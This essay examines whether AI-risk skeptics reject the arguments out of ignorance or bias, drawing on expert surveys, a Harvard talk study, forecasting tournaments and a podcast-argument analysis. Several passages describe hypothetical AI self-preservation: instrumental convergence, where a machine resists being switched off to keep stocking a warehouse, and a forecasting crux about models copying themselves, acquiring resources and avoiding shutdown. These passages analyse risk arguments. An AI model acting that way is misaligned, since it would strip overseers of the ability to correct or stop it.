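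Studies of AI warnings have mostly varied the message rather than who delivers it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read passages by different authors, but the text changed along with the author. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. The theme itself may put people off, whoever presents it, although the test concerned what would mobilize people, not what they believe.

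The complaints about messengers have also changed as the messengers did. In 2016 Cegłowski saw a cult, and by 2023 critics saw executives promoting their products. Different people made these complaints, so they need not be inconsistent. But a skeptic whose doubts really depend on the messenger should be able to say in advance whose warning would change his mind. If he would reject amateurs as cranks, executives as salesmen and academics as grant-seekers, he probably doubts the risk for some other, possibly good, reason.

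## Whether skeptics are unfamiliar with the arguments

Two of the six types of skeptic on Yampolskiy's list are people who have not read the literature on AI risk and people who know only weak versions of its arguments. More information may not help a biased person, who misuses it, but it should change the mind of someone who is merely uninformed. If ignorance explains skepticism, people who know less about the arguments should doubt the risk more, and skeptics should become more worried as they learn.

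Unfamiliarity with an argument explains a person's doubt only if hearing the argument would have persuaded them. An accuser who says "you would worry if you had read the papers" is therefore assuming that the papers are convincing, which the skeptic may deny. Researchers can test whether the arguments change people's minds, but that wouldn't show the arguments are good, because bad arguments also persuade people.

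### An argument that many experts have not met

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Suppose a company tells a machine to keep a warehouse stocked. The machine can't do this if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. More money and computing power would also help it stock the warehouse, as they would with almost any other task.

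Some skeptics say that a machine won't protect itself unless someone programs it to. The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine pursuing almost any goal has reason to protect itself, because being shut down would usually keep it from achieving that goal. Skeptics can answer that this applies only to machines that plan far ahead to pursue a fixed goal, and that companies needn't build those. But skeptics who have never heard of instrumental convergence can't have considered whether that answer works.

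Severin Field's paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports how many experts know this and other ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Most of the recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to PhD students, professional contacts and fellows of a Cambridge program on AI safety, who made up most of the ten safety researchers in the sample. Participants rated their knowledge of eight concepts on a five-step scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Nobody was unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms, and the table shows the results for the other seven concepts.

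| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
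| Logistic regression | A standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Models of which variables depend directly on each other, such as neighboring pixels | 41% |

More than a third of the experts in the survey had heard of instrumental convergence. They included the 21% who said they knew it fairly well or well, another 16% who knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63%, who had heard the name. The survey's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.

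People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. 43% of the experts were unfamiliar with the phrase "empirical risk minimization", though it is roughly what most machine learning researchers do whenever they train a model. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, though far fewer claimed to know the theory that predicts this.

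### Tools and agents

Field also asked participants how much they agreed with nine statements. About 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

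The answers formed two clusters. People who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. The other view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Experts with the tool view wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and knew less about the theory of AI safety.

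The main evidence for the charge of ignorance is a weak correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated. Squaring that figure shows that the two answers share about 5% of their variation. With roughly 100 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to almost zero. Field therefore overstates the result in concluding that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower assessments of the risk.

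Familiarity correlated more strongly with some beliefs than with others. The strongest correlation was −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people can always turn AI off. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was smaller for the belief that future AIs will be mere tools. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% held this belief, compared with 41% of the others.

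These gaps give a rough upper limit on how much of the skepticism unfamiliarity could explain. If unfamiliarity caused the whole of each gap, teaching every expert the concepts would lower the share who think future AIs will be mere tools from 37% to 29%, so about four-fifths of that belief would remain. The share who trust the off switch would fall further, from 35% to 15%.

### What else could produce the correlation

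People's opinions about AI may explain how much they know about the arguments, rather than the other way around. Someone already worried about AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary, while someone who thinks AI is a tool has little reason to study how machines might come to protect themselves.

The ten safety researchers may also account for much of the result. They know the theory because it is their job, and few people take that job if they think the risk is overstated. Asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27, and people in industry 3.57.

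A small group this different can create a correlation by itself. Suppose the safety researchers averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4, everyone else averaged 1, and familiarity had no connection with opinion among everyone else. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and their opinion differed from the others' by about 1.7 points. If familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.4 and opinion one of 1.2, the correlation across the whole sample would be

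(0.09 × 0.91 × 2.5 × (−1.7)) / (1.4 × 1.2) ≈ −0.2

The calculated correlation is nearly as large as the one Field found. The published correlation therefore can't establish that knowledge matters among ordinary researchers. The calculation doesn't prove that knowledge is irrelevant among them, because the familiarity figures are assumptions.

Field also found that familiarity with Markov random fields, a technical topic unrelated to safety, had a correlation of 0.28 with thinking that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.14 with that opinion, which could easily be due to chance. This kind of skepticism therefore went with knowing more about machine learning and had no clear link to knowing less about AI safety, which is another reason to be careful about accusing skeptics of not knowing the arguments.

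People who knew less about Markov random fields tended to be less inclined to think AGI is too far away, and a skeptic could use this to accuse the worried of ignorance. Many researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues already made that accusation. But the skeptic's inference would be no better than the believer's, because safety researchers may have produced this correlation too. They knew less than others about Markov random fields and were the least inclined to think AGI is too far away.

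### Five minutes of reading

An experiment avoids reverse causation because the experimenter decides who receives the information. Field gave each participant one of four short passages at random and asked for their opinions before and after reading it. One, by Stuart Russell, was about the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, dealt mostly with the dangers of other technologies. A third, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, told a vivid story about the near future. The fourth, the control, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

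Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Those who read about catastrophe responded much like those who read the WIRED article. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. With groups of that size, the effects of two passages would have to differ by more than 0.8 standard deviations to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading for under five minutes would seldom change people's opinions of their own field that much.

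Some participants also said why the passages had failed to persuade them. One complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extrapolating from a trend, pointing out that Moore's law, continued indefinitely, would produce impossibly small transistors. Defenders of the passage may have a good reply, such as that the trend needs to last only a few more years. But readers like these knew at least one argument and rejected it for a reason, so repeating it would not help.

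### An evening at Harvard

A longer event in March 2026 seems to support the charge better. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. Kestin raised objections, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

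In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. They used the extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but added an instruction to assume that companies can develop AI largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (midpoints of 50% and 70%), which makes the change look larger than it was, because the average rose by only six points and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times.

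People who had known less beforehand moved further. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
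| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this pattern if information changes the minds of people who lack it. Those who knew a great deal had presumably already heard most of what Soares said and taken it into account. The figures for experts come from just two people who lowered their estimates, so they are no evidence that expertise makes people more skeptical.

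However, the audience contained few skeptics. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The event may show that a lecture can make worried newcomers more worried, but the charge of ignorance is about people who aren't worried, and they would probably not attend a talk on a book with that title.

The study also had no control group. Newcomers might have moved just as far in the other direction after a talk by a skeptic, in which case they were following the speaker rather than learning the facts. Some may have felt obliged to give a higher number after listening to Soares, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-authored the study of his own talk, and the organizers did not ask people how familiar they had been with the subject until after they had heard him.

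The answers people gave before the talk fit the charge worst. If ignorance makes people doubt the risk, newcomers should have arrived with lower estimates than people who knew the subject well, but Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and estimates. After the talk, people who had known more beforehand tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25). Self-selection may have hidden a link that exists in the wider population, because newcomers who thought the risk tiny had little reason to attend.

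Information does not always work best on newcomers. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect did not differ significantly between people who remembered hearing many counterarguments before and people who had heard few. Perhaps those who had heard many had not heard the ones that would change their minds. If so, counting the arguments a skeptic has heard, or the terms he recognizes, is a poor way to find out whether he is missing something important.

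### Ninety-seven conversations

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers individually in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each, which made it possible to present an argument and hear why someone rejected it. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2023), Gates looked for traits associated with accepting the arguments. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to accept them. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a scientist has written, than those who accepted them. This counts against the view that only marginal researchers worry about AI, though a high h-index doesn't show that a researcher is right about the future.

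Thirty interviewees who had not heard of AI alignment agreed, at some point in the conversation, that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Their previous silence on the subject was not skepticism, since they accepted the argument once somebody explained it.

Others heard the arguments and rejected them. Of the 91 who responded to the argument from instrumental convergence, 36 never called it valid. The most common objections were that developers would not give an AI the kind of goal that creates the problem, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Gates had just explained the argument to them, so they knew it, though they may not have known how its defenders answer these objections.

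Five to six months later, Gates asked the researchers whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 42 of the 82 who answered said yes, which is a lot for a single conversation. But Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, and some may have said yes to be polite to an interviewer they had liked. Gates suspected that newcomers were more likely to be affected, but found it hard to tell. Whether researchers had heard of AI safety or alignment before had almost no correlation with whether they said, at the end of the interview, that they had changed their minds.

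A larger survey also gives the charge only modest support. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. When asked a related question, how likely human-level AI is to have extremely bad long-run effects, both groups gave a median of 5%. They warn that people may think about the subject a lot because they are concerned. Even if thought alone caused the difference between 5% and 9%, it would not make a typical skeptic expect a catastrophe.

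Some researchers may also doubt the arguments because they rarely hear them discussed. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew the Chinese research community described widespread skepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A professor from China said that companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". Several Europeans contrasted their own doubts with the mindset of Silicon Valley. These are a few people's impressions, though, and in the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had graduated in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction (10%) than those from North America or Europe (5%). Someone can doubt an intelligence explosion and still think AI might kill everyone, so a researcher's distance from Silicon Valley doesn't show how worried they are.

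### Skeptics who might learn something

The charge of ignorance is most plausible against people who reject the risk because they think someone could always switch the AI off. Their objection has a well-known reply, and in Field's survey, trust in the off switch had the strongest link with not knowing the relevant ideas. They may still be right if developers can build machines that don't resist being switched off, but that is a different and better argument.

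The charge of unfamiliarity also fits some people who think human-level machines will never exist. Thirty of Gates's interviewees said so at some point, and nine of them also estimated when such machines might arrive. Gates checked four of the nine, and they seemed to have said "never" before giving an estimate. These researchers had perhaps not thought much about whether AGI is possible until somebody asked.

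The charge of unfamiliarity fits badly with skeptics who think AGI is too distant to worry about. In Field's survey, they tended to know more about at least one technical subject. The charge also doesn't explain well why someone would rather work on fraud or surveillance, because that person can understand instrumental convergence and still think that nobody knows how to make use of it.

Some skeptics know the subject but have missed a particular reply. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* draws on interviews with 22 effective altruists, whose movement discusses AI risk constantly. The interviewer found some skeptics' arguments well reasoned, but thought others relied on points that had already been convincingly refuted in texts they had never come across. The two sides disagree partly about whether such refutations are convincing. But naming the missing text is more useful than charging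 a skeptic with ignorance, because the skeptic can then read it and answer.

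## What happens when skeptics study the arguments at length

Field's participants read for less than five minutes, and Soares had one evening with his Harvard audience. By contrast, over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI to take part in an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

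*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in detail, and members of the team published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The table shows their estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

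| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six attributed this to the response of governments and the public to AI since the release of GPT-4 that spring, rather than to anything the skeptics had told them.

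The definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than usual, covering only human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy that lasted at least a million years. It excluded a future in which machines permanently ruled over billions of people, which the AI Impacts surveys would count. The groups also disagreed about a disaster that could leave many survivors. The median skeptic saw a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant saw a 32% chance.

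### How the institute chose the participants

Twenty-two people can't represent skeptics in general, and the institute recruited them because they disagreed. The skeptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in its larger 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament moved neither side's views much. Anyone persuaded by those discussions would probably not have qualified as a skeptic the following year. The organizers also looked for people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others, so the skeptics were probably harder to persuade and better informed than most.

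Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The result would have disappointed a funder who hoped skeptics would change their minds, but Open Philanthropy's staff recommended many of the concerned participants and so affected who presented the case for concern.

### Could they state the other side's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered several explanations for the disagreement, starting with whether the groups misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, they asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group listed the same skeptical arguments that the skeptics did: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics also knew the concerned group's arguments about instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to hurry.

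The concerned group's own list began with the argument that *survival* would require many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' version left this out. The omission could be important, because a skeptic who thinks catastrophe requires a long run of events may not realize that the concerned group thinks the same about survival. However, the report quotes only one concerned participant making the argument, so it may not have been central to the group's case.

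Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate", which seems right. People can summarize an argument and still miss what makes it persuasive, but these skeptics had clearly seen more than the headlines.

### What a crux is worth

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To find out, participants and staff looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. They came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions drawn from these ideas, and about an hour on each of four.

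One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer would reduce disagreement for each of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The table gives the estimates for the median pair, Blake and Yael (both aliases).

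| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find these abilities, and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two figures by taking the geometric mean of the odds:

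√((0.15 / 0.85) × (0.315 / 0.685)) ≈ 0.285, which is a probability of 0.285 / 1.285 ≈ 22%

The gap they should expect after learning the answer is therefore

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point, or 5%, less than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give slightly different figures, 21.48 points and 5.35%, probably because they scored the change on a logarithmic scale.

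If METR did find the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because her estimate would rise by 7.6 points and his by 0.02. The expected gap shrinks only because Yael would worry less if 2030 came without such a finding. Other skeptics would respond more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of having to make that change.

Asked to suppose that by 2030 AIs had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events, the median skeptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3%, 13 times the original estimate. That is still low, but it may not reflect stubbornness, since many skeptics expected society to respond well to early signs of harm. Some of the concerned participants may have thought so too, since their median for this case was 17%, below their usual 25%. Their median had been 37% in a quicker version of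 the question, so figures from so few people depend a good deal on the wording and on how long people think.

A weak crux is also poor evidence that someone is closed-minded. By the rule Carlsmith used, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that the estimate will ever reach 1%, so no question about the next few years could be expected to move that person far. Participants may also have imagined different events. A worried person told that an AI had resisted being shut down might picture it defying a government, while a skeptic might picture a minor incident that barely met the definition.

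### The next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that over the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

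A skeptic who spread that 30% evenly over the thousand years would expect about a 2.3% chance of one of these outcomes by 2100. The concerned group placed most of its 40% before 2100. The median skeptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median concerned participant gave 2045.

Normalcy bias and the absurdity heuristic are poor explanations for these skeptics' views. People who expect machines to outperform them at nearly all mental work, and who see a 30% chance of an eventual disaster, have not dismissed the idea as science fiction. An accuser could reply that it is comforting to believe the danger is four centuries away. The long delay between powerful AI and AI's dominance needs explaining, and the institute lists it as a question for further research. Some skeptics argued that causing severe harm would take strong physical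 as well as mental abilities, and that people would still be needed for a long tail of tasks.

### Arguments with many steps

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

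This distrust is reasonable because any step in a long argument may be wrong, and the person making the argument may have missed a step entirely. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that risk believers need long arguments because they predict a break with the past, whereas skeptics can point to the past. Another replied that this explains why the arguments are long but does not make them more reliable. Someone also asked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only about AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to.

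General distrust of long arguments can't justify an estimate as low as 0.12%, however. Suppose a skeptic would put the risk at 25% if the case for concern were sound and at zero if it weren't. If he believes that 19 out of 20 such arguments fail, he should put the risk at 1.25% (0.05 × 25%). To reach 0.12%, he would have to give the argument only about a one-in-200 chance of being sound. For that he needs objections to this particular argument, and the skeptics had several, including the difficulty of killing everyone and their view that 2100 is too soon.

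### Why the estimates stayed apart

The typical skeptic in this study spent 80 hours on the work, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their skepticism. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible explanation, along with worldviews that people find hard to put into words. People can also study the same evidence, respond to it sensibly and still disagree widely because their initial views were so different.

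Suppose a skeptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person who puts it at 25% see the same evidence, and both agree it is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Under Bayes' rule, the skeptic should move to 0.4% and the concerned person to 57%. The gap between them more than doubles, even though they have responded to the evidence in the same way. To bring the skeptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be about 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

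Calling a starting point a prior doesn't make it reasonable, because in either group the prior may have come from optimism, fear or the people someone spends time with. One commenter thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster could have gone up to 2% or 3% and lost little. That is another debunking charge, and it needs the same support as the charges against skeptics. The failure to converge doesn't provide that support, since the skeptics' refusal to move toward 25% is no better evidence of bias than the concerned group's refusal to move toward 0.1%.

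The project made a later test possible, because participants recorded how they would respond to events that had not yet happened. If METR finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the skeptics then stay at 0.1% without a new reason, that will be evidence that they are entrenched. The same applies to concerned participants who don't lower their estimates if nothing of the kind has happened by 2030. But their median would fall only from 25% to about 23%, so it would be hard to detect if they hadn't moved.

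### Following one's peers

Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic's estimate would move to 1% if, in 2030, the typical superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and to 0.02% otherwise. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs.

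This could be social influence, since people who want to keep their colleagues' respect have a reason to follow them whether or not those colleagues are right. But it could also be sensible deference. If careful people who have long called the risk tiny suddenly call it serious, they have probably learned something important, even if an onlooker doesn't yet know what it is. Rosenberg and colleagues think deference is the more likely explanation, but they could not separate the two. An experiment could try to do so by giving participants all the new evidence before telling them how their peers had responded. If participants still followed their peers just as closely, it could not be mainly because they took their peers' views as a sign of evidence they hadn't seen. They might still be using those views to check their own interpretation of the evidence.

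Each group also trusted its own kind of expert more. The median skeptic would not change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers became less worried, while the concerned group would become somewhat more worried if the superforecasters did. Trusting one's own side is reasonable if the trust rests on something other than agreement about AI. Superforecasters' record on short-range questions is one such basis, though it may not carry over to a question about 2100.

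### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what people say in public, where they don't have to address each other's arguments as participants in a moderated project do. The study used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately picked out each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a third model combined the results. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgments and definitions.

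The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different guests. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk. For these pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the speakers. The table leaves out root disagreements about definitions, which made up about 4% of the total.

| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
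|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests mostly disagreed about what AI will do and what will follow from it. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for developers to add safeguards along the way, and thinks good AI systems could stop rogue ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and says there would be no second chance after an existential disaster.

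Optimists also made long arguments. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. In this example, the models found 15 premises in LeCun's argument and eight in Yampolskiy's.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by the models, and they did not check the later sorting of disagreements. Most of the arguments also include at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models inferred.

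The study can't establish how often guests give psychological explanations for their opponents' views, because it has no category for claims about why people believe things. The models may also have dropped such remarks when they condensed each interview to the guest's views on AI. Still, none of the seven disagreements the models found between LeCun and Yampolskiy concerns either man's motives, even though Yampolskiy has written at length about skeptics' biases.

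Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasons people give for their opinions may differ from their private reasoning. A skeptic may have felt hopeful about AI first and found his arguments later. One way to check is to ask whether a person's estimate would change if the stated reason no longer held. The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected allow a rough version of this test. Many skeptics said that extinction is unlikely because killing everyone is hard. Their median estimate would be 0.75% if top superforecasters became more than 90% confident that a technology able to kill everyone would exist by 2100, and 0.19% if they did not, so this reason seems to matter to them. Skeptics also said that people will probably solve the alignment problem, yet their median would stay at 0.10% whether or not experts agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution. They may have already assumed that someone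 would find one in time, or given little weight to theory, but this reason may also have contributed little to their doubt.

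## What the forecasting record shows

Skeptics and risk believers have both made forecasts that anyone can now check. If a group is biased, its errors should fall mostly in one direction, rather than on both sides as we would expect from honest uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score AI will reach next year on each of 20 tests. If the real score is higher than her forecast 11 times and lower nine times, she may know little about AI, but her errors don't lean either way. If it is higher 19 times, she almost certainly expects too little of AI, because an unbiased forecaster would guess too low that often in only about one of every 50,000 such sets of forecasts. This assumes the results are independent. If a single invention raised all the scores, she made one mistake rather than 19. A bias like hers would explain why skeptics and believers disagree only if it were stronger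 in skeptics than in believers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

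The organizers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. They could not wait until 2100 to pay winners, so for later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

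| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters doubted that catastrophe was likely but still considered preventing it a priority. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

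Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and nobody knows whether the skill helps with forecasting events 80 years away. Superforecasters beat experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have discussed such forecasts with each other before.

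### Four results that surprised both groups

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
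| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving a low probability to what happened isn't always a mistake. If a score could fall in any of ten equally likely ranges, a perfect forecaster would give each range 10%. But in all four cases AI did better than the participants had expected. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

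These results support the charge that skeptics expect too little change, at least in what AI can do. But an unbiased forecaster would guess too low on all four questions about one time in 16 if the questions were unrelated, and more often here because better language models helped with all of them.

Forecasters in other contests have erred in the same direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests. They underestimated progress again in his follow-up for 2023, and experts underestimated it even more. People who forecast AI progress seem to expect too little on such tests, but superforecasters are not always less accurate than experts.

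The errors also don't show what caused them. A superforecaster in 2022 might have assumed the world would stay as it was, which would fit normalcy bias. Or she might have known little about language models and relied on an old trend, in which case she needed better information about AI.

### Hydrogen and captured carbon

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, which is evidence against the idea that superforecasters generally expect too little change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times as much.

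The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields. This made them less accurate about AI, where change came quickly, and more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, where it came slowly. They may therefore be more cautious than experts about new technology in general, but caution is a bias only if it makes forecasts worse on the whole.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in its tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. By comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

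Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue, did at least as well as the individual participants. The success of the no-change rule weakens the case for treating an expectation of little change as a sign of bias. But the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a good score on such questions is weak evidence of skill at foreseeing a disaster. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule.

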